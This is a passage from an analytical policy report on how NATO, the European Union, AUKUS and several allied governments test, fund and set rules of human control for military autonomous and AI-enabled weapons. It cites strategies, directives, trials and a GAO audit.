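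The Rapid Adoption Action Plan is compatible with this advice. It promises "continuous, iterative" testing, and repeated trials of a changing product are better than one long trial before purchase. Faster adoption may also be safer, because a drone that spent five years in trials might enter service with software that cannot cope with current jamming or recognise current vehicles. But the plan gives no schedule for tests after a product enters service. It also does not require allies to retest a weapon when an update alters how it selects targets, a change that the ICRC believes calls for a new legal review.

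Under the plan, NATO intends to award Innovation Badges to products that have passed tests in recognised test centres or exercises. A buyer in another country could then avoid repeating the tests. For an AI-enabled weapon, a useful badge would name the software version and test conditions; without these details, it could mislead buyers. The plan describes the badges as showing "maturity and readiness", but does not explain whether they cover the Principles of Responsible Use or lapse after a major update.

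NATO's *Alliance Digital Strategy*, from January 2026, gives the principles slightly less weight than the revised AI strategy of 2024 did. It calls for faster and wider use of AI in the alliance's digital services "with consideration for" the principles, whereas the 2024 strategy required adoption "in accordance with" them. Its indicators of progress include how much AI has improved operational effectiveness, but none measures whether projects follow the principles. The digital strategy covers information technology, not weapons, so it is better evidence of NATO's priorities than of the rules for any drone.

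Those priorities may partly reflect American influence. ICDS (2026), an Estonian think tank, argues that the United States, driven by competition with China, has "cast aside many of the concerns that underpinned NATO’s AI Strategy". It adds that European governments still put more weight on safe and accountable adoption, though their actual use of military AI is uneven. Because American companies dominate the AI industry, a European ally that wants slower and more careful testing may have to request it from suppliers whose largest customer wants them to move quickly.

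### Test ranges and the REPMUS exercise

NATO has made visible progress in providing test sites. In March 2024 its start-up accelerator, DIANA, doubled its network to 182 test centres. At the Hague summit, Estonia, Finland, Italy, Latvia, the Netherlands and Sweden agreed to set up a network of Innovation Ranges, permanent sites for testing new technology in realistic conditions. Latvia's range for uncrewed systems began its first formal testing campaign in March 2026, almost three and a half years after ministers approved the autonomy plan.

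Regular exercises with autonomous systems were another intended outcome of the plan, and the one with the best public evidence. At REPMUS, an exercise hosted by Portugal, navies and companies experiment with uncrewed vessels and other maritime robots. The 2026 edition ran from 31 August to 25 September. NATO (2026) counted more than 3,700 participants, 300 uncrewed systems, 60 research and development companies and representatives of 36 navies. NATO has only 32 members, so partner countries must have taken part too.

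According to NATO, the exercise included "integrating and assessing" uncrewed maritime systems. Engineers can answer some questions about integration fairly directly, such as whether one navy's ship can display the position of another's underwater drone, whether a robot boat accepts a task from an ally's control station, and whether the radio links interfere with one another. Shared data matters too, and in slides from 2024 Nguyen had suggested using REPMUS to set up a pilot "data space" where allies would pool information about the underwater environment.

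Passing all these tests would not show whether a fleet's operators can control it. To test that, the organisers could put an officer from one navy in charge of five armed boats from another and place a fishing vessel among the simulated targets. They would measure how often officers notice that the software has misidentified the vessel and how long they take to stop the attack, then repeat the trial with twenty boats or with the radio link jammed. NATO's figures for REPMUS give the size of the exercise but do not show whether anyone ran such a trial. With 60 companies at the event, some participants may have run one without publicising it. Without published results, REPMUS is good evidence that allies are learning to connect their machines, but it does not show how well people can control them.

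### Drone Edge and the marketplace

The largest sums are going into defence against drones. Allies launched an initiative called Drone Edge on 7 July 2026, during the Ankara summit. NATO (2026) announced that over $40 billion would go to counter-drone capabilities over the next five years. The money comes from the allies, and the announcement does not separate new spending from purchases they had already planned. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, presented the initiative as a response to the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East and to "repeated drone incursions" into allied territory.

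Drone Edge serves the autonomy plan's aim of defending against hostile autonomous systems, but it may also lead allies to acquire many more autonomous weapons. When dozens of cheap drones arrive together, a crew has little time to consider each shot, so buyers will be tempted by guns and interceptors that select their own targets. The July announcement sets no requirement for human involvement.

To speed up purchases, NATO promised a marketplace of counter-drone systems that are "NATO-tested, NATO-compatible, and available for purchase". It opened the marketplace on 5 November (NATO, 2026). Compatibility presumably means that a system works with allied radars and networks. The July announcement does not define "tested", which could refer to how many drones a system hits, how well it resists jamming, or whether its operator can call off a shot when a civilian aircraft comes into range. A gun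 could do well on the first two tests and badly on the third, so a government buying in a hurry would want to see the results separately.

The initiative's most concrete investment in people is a target to have five times as many drone operators in allied armed forces by the end of 2027. To train them, NATO is extending a multinational aircrew training programme that has 16 centres in eight countries. The target suggests that allies expect people to go on flying drones in large numbers. But steering one drone by video is a different skill from supervising ten that steer themselves, where the hard part is staying alert and knowing when to distrust the software. The Alliance Digital Strategy calls for training in how personnel should work with AI-enabled systems, but it sets no number or date for that training.

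NATO is also drawing on Ukraine's experience. A joint programme launched in November 2025 has up to €50 million for innovation competitions, and the first offered €10 million in contracts for air defence and counter-drone technology. On 29 October 2026, DIANA and Ukraine signed a memorandum on developing and testing technologies together (NATO, 2026). Ukrainian units can test a system against an enemy who changes tactics to defeat it, which a peacetime range does not offer.

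### Standards for controlling one another's drones

Allies were working on shared control of drones long before they had a plan for autonomy. NATO's main standard for this, Standardisation Agreement (STANAG) 4586, dates from the 2000s. It defines the messages that pass between an uncrewed aircraft and a control station, with a software module to translate between the common format and each aircraft's own commands. It has five levels of interoperability. At the first, an ally receives a drone's images through somebody else's system. At the second, it receives them directly from the drone, and at the third it can also operate the camera or other payload. At the fourth, it can fly the aircraft except for launch and recovery, and at the fifth it can do those too.

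Radio hardly works under water, so machines there communicate by sound. NATO adopted a common acoustic standard, JANUS, in 2017. It lets equipment from different makers exchange short messages, but in its basic form it carries only about 80 bits per second. A submerged drone could use JANUS to report that it had found a mine, but not to send video for an officer on another country's ship to examine before approving a detonation.

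These standards determine whether a command can get through. STANAG 4586 was designed for remotely controlled aircraft, and its levels describe which functions a control station can access, not how much of the decision-making is automated. An officer might have level-four control of a drone that needs a command for every turn, or of one that searches an area and selects its own targets, but the officer's role in a strike would be very different in each case. Technical access to an ally's armed drone also does not give anyone permission to use it.

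Newer aircraft will make this gap more important. The JAPCC paper places NATO at the "beginning" of its work on autonomous aircraft that fly missions alongside crewed fighters. Its authors do not speak for NATO, but they wrote the paper to help NATO staffs prepare. The capabilities they list as still to be built include interoperability standards for a shared modular design, and legal and ethical frameworks for using the aircraft. They also want "clearly defined authorities for machine-led operations". In one of their scenarios, autonomous aircraft on NATO's eastern flank destroy Russian Geran-2 attack drones "as authorised", then land at dispersed sites where allies refuel and rearm them. The scenario does not specify who gives the authorisation.

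NATO has more power to require technical compatibility than responsible use. The Alliance Digital Strategy is advisory for member states until they join the shared networks that support a NATO-led operation, when it becomes mandatory. This formally includes the strategy's sentence on the Principles of Responsible Use, but that sentence calls only for "consideration".

NATO could use the same condition of entry to impose a stricter rule. Before an armed drone connected to a shared network, its owner would have to declare which functions run without a person, which software version has passed which tests, and who can stop an attack. No ally would have to change its own policy on the use of force, and a commander would at least know what each contingent had brought. Allies might still struggle to agree, because these details would help an enemy defeat the weapon if they leaked.

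## How do the European Union and AUKUS plan for autonomous systems?

Since 2021, European Union law has barred the EU's main fund for military research from paying for lethal autonomous weapons that people cannot meaningfully control. AUKUS, a security partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, has concentrated on trials in which its members have run one another's software, steered one another's vehicles and fired one another's weapons. They have published very little about how much control a person must keep. Twenty-three of the EU's 27 members and two of the three AUKUS countries also belong to NATO.

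### What the European Defence Fund may not pay for

The European Defence Fund pays companies and research institutes from different countries to develop military technology together. Its budget for 2021 to 2027 is €9.45 billion, a third of it for research and the rest for development. *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) sets the conditions for funding.

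Article 10 makes projects ineligible if they develop lethal autonomous weapons that do not offer "the possibility for meaningful human control" over which targets the weapon chooses and attacks in "strikes against humans". The Fund can still support early warning systems and countermeasures "for defensive purposes".

The same article excludes products that international law already prohibits. The regulation's preamble, which appears in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2018)476*, adds that eligibility should follow developments in international law. If a future treaty required EU members to give up some kind of autonomous weapon, the Fund would have to stop supporting it, even if the regulation itself had not changed.

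In *The European Defence Fund*, Turek (2024) calls the regulation the first legally binding international act to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons. Turek is a lawyer at the European Parliament but wrote in a personal capacity.

The main difference between the rule and NATO's principles is that a project that breaks the rule cannot get EU funding. Suppose firms in Germany, Poland and Spain want to develop a loitering munition that hunts for soldiers and gives its operator no way to intervene. They must first assess the ethics of their own proposal. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then screens it with the help of independent experts and orders a fuller assessment if it finds serious issues, all before anyone signs a funding agreement. The Commission must reject a proposal that is not ethically acceptable, and this one would also be ineligible under Article 10. The firms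 would get no money even if all three governments considered the munition lawful and its human-machine interaction "appropriate".

The condition can also restrict money that does not come from the EU, because it covers the whole project. The Fund's basic rate for a prototype is 20 per cent of eligible costs, although bonuses can raise it, so a €10 million prototype might receive €2 million from the EU. The firms could not spend that €2 million on navigation and pay for the forbidden targeting software themselves. They could, however, ask the Fund to support a navigation system as a separate project and later fit it to a weapon that a single government had paid for.

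### How far the rule reaches

The regulation defines 24 terms but does not define "lethal autonomous weapons" or "meaningful human control". The Commission and its experts have to interpret both, and several cases are open to argument.

A munition might have one mode in which an operator approves every strike and another in which it selects targets alone. On a literal reading, the Fund could support this munition because it offers the "possibility" of control, even if its owners always used the second mode. The words "against humans" are also unclear. An attack on a tank usually kills the crew, but a developer could argue that the software selects vehicles, not people.

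The exception for defence is harder to interpret. The more natural reading is that the EU wanted to protect work on defences against other people's autonomous weapons, though an interceptor that shoots down drones hardly needs an exception, because it does not strike humans. The text does not rule out a wider reading, and the makers of a gun that guards a base against infantry might call it a countermeasure.

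Critics also doubt the screening. ENAAT (2025), a European network of campaigners against the arms trade, calls the applicants' self-assessments "basically a box-ticking exercise" and says the process is not transparent. It adds that the Commission excluded no company from the Fund's 2021 call. Those exclusions fall under the EU's general financial regulation, which deals with matters such as fraud, so their absence is weak evidence about the weapons rule. Even if no weapons had been rejected, that would not prove the screening lax, since firms that know the rule have little reason to submit a project that breaks it. The complaint about self-assessment is stronger, because applicants describe their own weapon, and a screener who never sees the software may struggle to tell whether an operator could stop it.

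The rule also has little influence beyond the projects the Fund supports. The Fund does not pay for producing or using weapons, the EU does not own the products of development projects, and the regulation leaves export policy to the member states. A government that has received a controllable munition could later pay for an update that removes the control, or develop an uncontrollable munition entirely with national money. The rule is therefore more binding than anything in NATO's plan, but it covers much less.

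### A fifteen-year plan for the technology

*The EDA Action Plan on Autonomous Systems* (2024) is the closest EU counterpart to NATO's plan. It comes from the European Defence Agency, which helps EU governments develop military equipment together. The plan took effect in January 2024 and has three phases of about five years each, ending in 2038. By then, the agency wants European forces to have swarms for long-lasting surveillance, swarms that carry supplies, and crewed and uncrewed systems that attack targets together. These systems would include aircraft, vehicles and vessels.

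The plan starts with a shared taxonomy, an agreed way of naming and classifying these systems. The agency notes that the Pentagon, NATO and a group of civil drone regulators all define autonomy differently. It also criticises existing scales for ranking machines as if their level of autonomy were fixed and for neglecting how people and machines work together. This criticism applies to the Altius drone, whose place on such a scale depends on what its owners let it do.

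European manufacturers use different navigation methods, controls and interfaces, which makes their machines hard to combine. The agency's principle is to use civilian standards as much as possible and military ones where necessary. Civilian standards are often cheaper and quicker to adopt, but a civilian radio standard may not be designed to resist enemy jamming.

Testers traditionally try to cover every situation a system might meet, but the agency considers this unfeasible for machines that adapt as they operate. Its plan calls for new ways to test AI, more simulation and specialised test ranges. It also proposes a shared EU platform where governments could test systems against common scenarios and measures, but so far the plan provides only for a business case to help them decide whether to create one.

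Similarly, there are no universal standards for certifying autonomous systems, so a company may face different criteria in each country where it wants to sell. The agency suggests discussing whether certification should include "learning" and "continuous surveillance" of a system after its approval. That could help with software updates, but manufacturers do not currently have to comply with any such requirement.

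The plan's only explicit limit on weapons is in its most advanced strand of work, which covers "close-to-fully autonomous systems" but excludes lethal autonomous weapons, without defining them. The EU priorities behind the plan nevertheless include loitering munitions, armed drones and "saturation tactics", which overwhelm a defence with numbers. These aims are compatible with the exclusion if people choose the targets, but the plan does not state that condition.

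The agency has set up a working group to monitor progress and report every year to the member states and its own board. NATO's public summary includes no such requirement. However, the reports go to governments, and the agency can coordinate those governments' work but cannot force a country to adopt a standard or certify a weapon in a particular way.

### The AI Act and the newest programmes

The AI Act, the general law on artificial intelligence that the EU adopted in 2024, does not regulate autonomous weapons. It excludes AI systems placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes them. According to its preamble, defence remains a national responsibility and international law is the better framework for AI in the use of lethal force. Because the exclusion depends on purpose, if a firm also sold its military image-recognition software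 to a police force, the Act would apply to the police version.

In May 2025 EU member states created SAFE, which provides up to €150 billion in EU loans for defence purchases, including drones and defences against them. In October 2025 the Commission proposed a European Drone Defence Initiative, intended to have initial capacity by the end of 2026 and to be fully working by the end of 2027. Article 10 of the Fund's regulation applies only to projects that the Fund supports, so it does not by itself cover weapons that governments buy with SAFE loans.

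In December 2025 the EU opened the Fund to Ukraine, a change that may matter more for autonomy. Ukrainian firms, which have more experience of drone warfare than most of their European partners, can now join its projects. The rule on lethal autonomous weapons applies to these joint projects, but not to what the same firms build for Ukraine's own forces.

### AUKUS shares software, then vehicles, then weapons

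Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS in September 2021. Its first pillar is a programme to provide Australia with conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarines. The second, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS Advanced Capabilities*, covers quantum technology, cyber, electronic warfare, undersea warfare, hypersonics, and autonomy and AI. Most public information about the autonomy work comes from announcements of trials, in which governments naturally emphasise success.

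The AUKUS partners began with software, AI models trained to recognise things such as vehicles in a drone's images. In April 2023, at Upavon airfield in England, they put jointly developed models on one another's surveillance drones. The Australian Department of Defence (2023) reported that the teams retrained models while the drones were flying and exchanged them between the three countries' aircraft. According to Janes (2023), a defence publication, the changes added new targets and adapted the models to changing missions. An Australian official quoted in The Independent said the partners shared the updated models immediately.

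This was a considerable technical achievement, but it makes the problem of software updates much harder. If the partners did the same with armed drones that select their own targets, it is hard to see how each of the three governments could complete the new legal review that the ICRC calls for while the drones were in the air.

The partners repeated the exercise in February and March 2024 (dates from Janes) during Project Convergence, a large American-led experiment. Drones from all three countries flew in the same airspace while a joint team retrained AI and loaded it onto them. The UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials* describes drones that let a human operator "locate, disable and destroy targets on the ground". It reports that AI reduced the time needed to identify targets, but does not give how much time was saved or the number of mistakes. The time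 saved is hard to judge without the error rate, because a faster system that mislabelled more vehicles might be worse.

Another trial was designed to find weaknesses. The UK government's *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration*, from February 2024, describes American and British robotic vehicles on missions such as route reconnaissance in Australia. Australian teams attacked them with lasers, electronic warfare and interference with satellite navigation. This is a better test than an unopposed demonstration, because one partner has an incentive to make the others' machines fail. The published account does not include how often the vehicles failed.

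At sea, the partners moved on to controlling one another's vehicles. In July 2025, an operating centre in Australia controlled Excalibur, a 12-metre British uncrewed submarine, while it was submerged in British waters. The Royal Navy (2025) said the centre was more than 10,000 miles from Excalibur's home port and called the result "interchangeability". The term implies that one country's crew or equipment can take the place of another's, which goes further than interoperability.

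They added a weapon in September 2026, when Excalibur fired an American heavyweight torpedo. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026) called this a "live firing" and the first launch of a torpedo from an uncrewed undersea vessel by either country. Rafidiarimanda's *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway* (2026) specifies that it was an inert exercise torpedo, launched off Scotland on 13 September. Both accounts can be right if "live" refers to the launch, not the warhead. Naval Today's *UK's uncrewed submarine fires torpedo in historic AUKUS trial* (2026) reports that the test validated the mechanical, electrical and software connections between torpedo and vessel. The test is therefore strong evidence that the two are compatible, but it shows very little about how an officer ashore would choose a target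 or stop an attack. The next project, Cutlass, will use a different underwater drone and is due to cover command and control.

In October 2026, companies brought undersea technology to an AUKUS exercise off San Diego. One British firm presented software that assigns tasks within a fleet of underwater drones. According to Newsroom America's *UK Defence Firms Showcase Underwater Tech at AUKUS Maritime Big Play* (2026), the software lets the drones cooperate with less central direction when communications are poor. This is useful under water, but the drones also make more decisions before a person hears from them.

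Companies can now combine such systems quickly. MarineLink's *SubSea Craft, NSI Demonstrate Autonomous Systems in Maritime Exercise* (2026) describes a multinational exercise off California in the same month, where a British uncrewed boat launched American underwater drones in simulated attacks on surface targets. The companies say they integrated, tested and demonstrated the combination within 48 hours.

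These experiments are now leading to operational equipment. On 30 May 2026 the three defence ministers announced the second pillar's first "signature project", which will develop sensors, weapons and other payloads for underwater drones. Deliveries should start in 2027. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' briefing *AUKUS Announces Its First Pillar II Signature Project* notes that the second pillar had drawn criticism for slow progress. The UK government's *Cutting-edge underwater tech for AUKUS forces to be developed through landmark partnership* says the payloads should work across all three countries' fleets, so an Australian drone might carry an American weapon and run British software.

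### What AUKUS has published about human control

The clearest public commitment is in the British announcement of the 2024 drone trial, which describes AUKUS as developing and deploying AI in a way that ensures "context-appropriate meaningful human control". This goes further than NATO's principles, which do not mention meaningful human control. But the announcement does not define the phrase, and "context-appropriate" allows the required degree of control to vary. It is also unclear how far the wording binds the United States, whose own policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment".

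*Joint Statement, AUKUS Defence Ministers' Meeting*, issued in May 2026 and reproduced by the Australian Naval Institute, lists strike among the purposes of the new payloads but does not mention human control. The partners have probably agreed on more in private. When Australia took control of Excalibur, someone must have decided which orders the operators could give and when Britain could take the vessel back. Publishing even an outline of that arrangement would give other allies a model to copy or criticise.

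The table compares the public commitments of NATO, the EU and AUKUS.

| | NATO | European Union | AUKUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | 32 allies | 27 states; Ukraine and some other European countries can also join Fund projects | Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States |
| Legal force | Political commitments | The Fund's rule is binding law for the projects it supports; the agency's action plan coordinates voluntary work | Political statements and joint projects; no binding rule on autonomy is public |
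| Money | Mostly national budgets; the plan's public summary contains no budget | €9.45 billion in the Fund for 2021 to 2027, plus newer programmes such as SAFE loans | Mostly national budgets, with small prizes such as £3 million for undersea technology |
| Stated rule on human control | "Clear human responsibility" and "appropriate human-machine interaction" | No Fund money for lethal autonomous weapons that lack the possibility of meaningful human control over strikes on people | "Context-appropriate meaningful human control", in a British announcement |
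| Who checks | Each ally; the Review Board offers tools, and NATO's own projects assess themselves | The Commission and independent experts screen applicants' self-assessments before funding | Each government, as far as is public |

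## How much human control does each ally require?

None of the governments of the United States, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium and Türkiye has published a general rule that a person must approve each strike by an autonomous weapon. Several reject weapons that are entirely outside human control, but they define these weapons so narrowly that few armies would want one. The United States rejects no class of autonomous weapon, but it has the most detailed public procedure for deciding whether to build a particular one.

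To compare the allies' policies, suppose an army wants a loitering munition that can search a square ten kilometres wide for an hour and attack any armoured vehicle its software recognises. An officer chooses the square and the hour, but nobody approves the specific target.

### What American policy asks of a weapon

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It does not define "appropriate", and judgment is a looser standard than control. An officer who studies an area, concludes that it holds enemy tanks and no civilian traffic, and launches a munition at it has exercised judgment, even if nobody can influence the munition afterwards.

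American diplomats defended this wording in a working paper for the UN talks in August 2018. They called "appropriate" a flexible term, because no fixed level of human judgment suits every context, and argued that the right level can vary even between functions of the same weapon.

American policy does not require a "human in the loop", although many people believe it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the phrase never appeared in Pentagon policy and that the directive did not ban autonomous weapons. The revision changed neither point. When it was released, Breaking Defense reported that it did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon.

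Some of the directive's requirements are firmer. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must stop or request further input from the operator. Its controls must show trained operators which actions the software will perform and which they must perform themselves. Testers must try it against opponents who adapt, and test it again after software changes. The munition in the example would therefore need something like a timer and a geographical boundary, and an army would have to check that they still worked after an update.

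These requirements allow for some error. The directive refers to minimising failures, which its glossary defines as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. The directive gives no figure for what is acceptable.

### Who approves an American weapon

In the United States, three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. Three officials must approve the weapons again before fielding, but the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering.

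At the development stage, the officials check that the design allows appropriate human judgment and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. They also check for a credible test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they require tests showing that operators can use the weapon properly and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. They also require a completed legal review and arrangements for monitoring the weapon in service.

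An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. This rule partly addresses the problem of software updates. If the munition's developers taught it to recognise supply trucks as well as tanks, they would probably need the officials' approval again. A small correction to how it recognises tanks would probably not need new approval, though the testing rules would still apply.

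Besides supervised defences of crewed ships and bases, the exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons, supervised defences of deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming. The exemptions for autonomous weapons apply only to "materiel" targets, meaning equipment. A gun that shoots down rockets over a base can therefore avoid the review, but it would need review if it were set to fire on attacking infantry.

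The debate about definitions therefore has practical consequences. In Just Security's example of drones searching for scattered tanks, the weapon would need only the ordinary procurement approvals if the strike were called semi-autonomous. If it were called autonomous, the weapon would also need approval from the three officials. Weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes raise a similar difficulty, because the directive requires a review for them but bases the exemption on whether anyone intends them to work autonomously. An army could buy a drone like the Altius, state that operators will choose every target, and avoid the review. Its commanders would then need approval before using the autonomous mode.

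In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The weapon must still meet the general standard of human judgment, and the armed services must still conduct their separate legal reviews. But senior officials no longer check whether the weapon meets that standard, at the time when pressure to field it is greatest.

Advocates and experts who spoke to Breaking Defense welcomed the 2023 version of the procedure because its flowchart and new working group turned an obscure process into one that officials could follow. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones, and called for transparent reviews and limited use of waivers. Both assessments seem right, because the procedure is clear about who must sign but does not require anyone to publish their decisions.

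The directive applies only within the Department of Defense. American officials must approve a foreign sale of an autonomous weapon, but after the sale, a Polish or Dutch unit follows its own government's rules on using it.

### The revision ordered in 2026

The directive may already be out of date. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June to speed up the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies, set a 90-day deadline for updating it. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* (2026) reports that the task fell to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. It is not publicly clear whether he met the 3 September deadline, and the 2023 version is the latest available for comparison with other allies' rules.

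The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) warned its clients that the update might "radically" change the American approach. The memorandum leaves this open, because an update could relax the standard of human judgment or only shorten the reviews. The political direction is clearer. In January, Hegseth declared that moving too slowly posed greater risks than "imperfect alignment" (AI that does not quite do what its users intend), and at the end of September he announced a new four-star Autonomous Warfare Command.

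A department can replace its own directive without a vote in Congress. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published by the Center for American Progress in October 2026, therefore calls for safeguards in the annual defence authorisation act. Human Rights Watch had also asked for national legislation. Both organisations campaign for tighter rules, but the legal point does not depend on their views. A statute would be harder to change, including for a future administration that wanted stricter limits.

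### Britain wants involvement, but offers no definition

In its June 2022 policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, Britain's Ministry of Defence opposes weapons that operate without meaningful and "context-appropriate" human involvement throughout their life. People can provide that involvement by supervising the weapon live or by setting limits on its operation beforehand. An officer could therefore satisfy the policy by choosing the area and time in which a munition operates.

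"Involvement" can cover designers and testers as well as the officer who launches the weapon. Including them is sensible because a badly designed target profile may do more harm than a hasty operator. But people involved only early in a weapon's life cannot know whether a bus will be in the square when the weapon is used.

In December 2023 a House of Lords committee published *Proceed with Caution*, a report on AI in weapons, which recommended that the UK government adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons. The government declined, and although it rejects weapons without proper human involvement, it has left open which weapons those are. Its procedural rules are more specific. JSP 936, a set of rules on dependable AI that the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, requires the main parts of the defence organisation to appoint senior officers for responsible AI, and requires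 more senior approval for riskier projects.

### What France means by fully autonomous

In April 2019, France's then defence minister, Florence Parly, said that France would not entrust decisions of life and death to a machine that acted fully autonomously and beyond human control. In an April 2021 opinion, the ministry's Defence Ethics Committee advised France to renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons but to allow partially autonomous ones under certain conditions.

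Under the committee's demanding definition, a fully autonomous weapon can change its own rules of operation beyond the framework people have set, and can decide to act without any assessment of the situation by military commanders. Few commanders would want one, whatever they thought about the ethics, because they could not rely on it to follow orders.

France would probably classify the loitering munition in the example as partially autonomous. The munition selects its own targets, but an officer has decided what it may attack, where and for how long, and its software cannot change those instructions. The United States classifies the same munition as an autonomous weapon and requires senior review. France can therefore declare that it bans autonomous weapons, and the United States can declare that it does not, even though both permit this munition. An allied planner who compared only the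 declarations would wrongly conclude that the two countries treat it differently in terms of whether it is allowed.

### Germany and the smaller allies

The coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and Liberals that took office in Germany in December 2021 rejected lethal autonomous weapons that are completely outside human control, and promised to work for an international ban on them. Much like the French definition, the word "completely" narrows this position to weapons over which humans have no control, so it does not cover a munition on which an officer has set limits.

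The Christian Democrats and Social Democrats replaced that text with a new coalition agreement in 2025. Its passage on military technology lists AI and uncrewed systems, including armed ones, among the things to acquire, and does not repeat the earlier rejection. This does not necessarily mean that Germany has changed its view, because a coalition agreement is a bargain between parties for one term of parliament, and neither agreement was a law on weapons.

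German legislators have a practical check that many of their counterparts lack. The Bundestag's budget committee must approve defence contracts worth more than €25 million, so before the ministry buys a munition, committee members can ask how an operator stops it, though they are not required to.

The Dutch government accepted advice in 2022 that weapons without meaningful human control should be banned, while weapons with partial autonomy could be lawful. Under Dutch policy, people exercise control in what the government's advisers call the "wider loop", which includes planning the attack, choosing the weapon and assessing the area before launch. A munition could meet this standard if its users had carried out these steps properly. In Belgium, the Chamber of Representatives adopted a resolution in July 2018 against the use of "killer robots" by the Belgian armed forces. The resolution expressed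 parliament's wishes but did not create a legal prohibition.

Türkiye has published no comparable national rule, although its companies export drones widely. Outsiders mostly have to rely on manufacturers' statements, such as STM's insistence that a person controls the Kargu-2's strikes. This makes it difficult for an allied commander to plan with Türkiye, even if its internal rules are strict.

| Ally | Is any class of weapon ruled out? | Must a person approve each engagement? | Who authorises development? | Law or policy? |
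|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | No; weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Three senior officials, unless an exemption or waiver applies | Department directive |
| United Kingdom | Weapons without meaningful, context-appropriate human involvement | No; people may set limits beforehand | The Ministry of Defence, at a level that rises with risk | Policy |
| France | Fully autonomous lethal weapons, narrowly defined | No, if the weapon stays within a commander's limits | The armed forces ministry | Policy, based on an ethics committee's opinion |
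| Germany | The 2021 coalition rejected weapons completely outside human control; the 2025 text on military technology does not repeat this | No general public rule | The Ministry of Defence; a parliamentary committee approves large contracts | Political commitments |
| Netherlands | Weapons without meaningful human control | No; control can lie in planning and launch | The Ministry of Defence | Policy |
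| Belgium | "Killer robots", in a parliamentary resolution | The resolution sets no detailed procedure | The Ministry of Defence | Non-binding resolution |
| Türkiye | None publicly | No public rule | The state's defence procurement bodies | No public rule specific to autonomy |

All seven must also obey international humanitarian law, which can forbid a particular strike even where national policy permits the weapon.

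### The case for and against "appropriate"

Governments have good reasons not to set a single level of human control for all weapons. A rule that a person must approve every burst of fire would make a ship's close-in gun useless, but it might be reasonable for a drone that targets people in a town. Flexible wording lets one policy cover both weapons, and lets officials require more control as they learn how a weapon fails.

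Fixed rules can also require human approval without ensuring human judgment. If a swarm presented an officer with forty targets a minute, the officer could comply with a rule requiring approval for each one but would have no time to assess them, so the rule would protect nobody. An officer who spent an hour studying the area before making a single decision to launch might exercise much better judgment.

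Critics reply that a standard with no minimum level of human control can permit almost anything. The people who decide what is "appropriate" belong to the organisation that wants the weapon, and outsiders rarely see their reasoning. It is also hard to show that a government has violated the standard if nobody can describe a weapon that would violate it.

The American directive does rule out some weapons, such as a munition with no way to limit where and when it attacks. But the limits have to match what the commander *intends*. A commander who meant to leave munitions searching a whole province for a week would satisfy that part of the directive if the munitions stayed in the province and stopped on time. The law of war might still forbid such an attack, but the standard of human judgment would add little further restriction.

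A better criticism of the flexible standard is that it sets no minimum. Governments could keep "appropriate" for most decisions and add a few fixed requirements, such as human approval for any strike aimed at people. The American exemptions already separate attacks on equipment from attacks on people, so officials evidently find the distinction workable. But a base under attack by infantry might need to fire faster than a person could approve each shot, and its commander would want an exception.

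### Do armed forces follow their own rules?

The best public evidence comes from the United States, where the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. On 14 October 2026, GAO published *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of how the Pentagon carries out its policy on "Responsible AI". The study covers six general tenets from 2021, on matters such as oversight, testing and training, but does not measure compliance with Directive 3000.09.

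Between June and August 2025, GAO asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one use of AI each. These were the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps, Space Force, two intelligence agencies and three other organisations. Some projects recognised targets automatically, while others processed surveillance data or helped with decisions. The Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). GAO cautioned that ten cases cannot show how common a problem is across the Pentagon.

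Four of the ten respondents reported that no requirements for their project matched the tenets. Seven expected someone to continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know whether anyone would. However, all ten had taken at least one step to apply the governance tenet, and nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to do so. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that some projects were at an early stage, which may explain some of the gaps.

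Six respondents to GAO's survey had identified risks in using their systems in operations. A team that looks for risks and records them is following the policy. The four respondents that had found none may have had safer projects, or may not have looked as hard. The survey cannot show which, because it relied on the teams' own reports.

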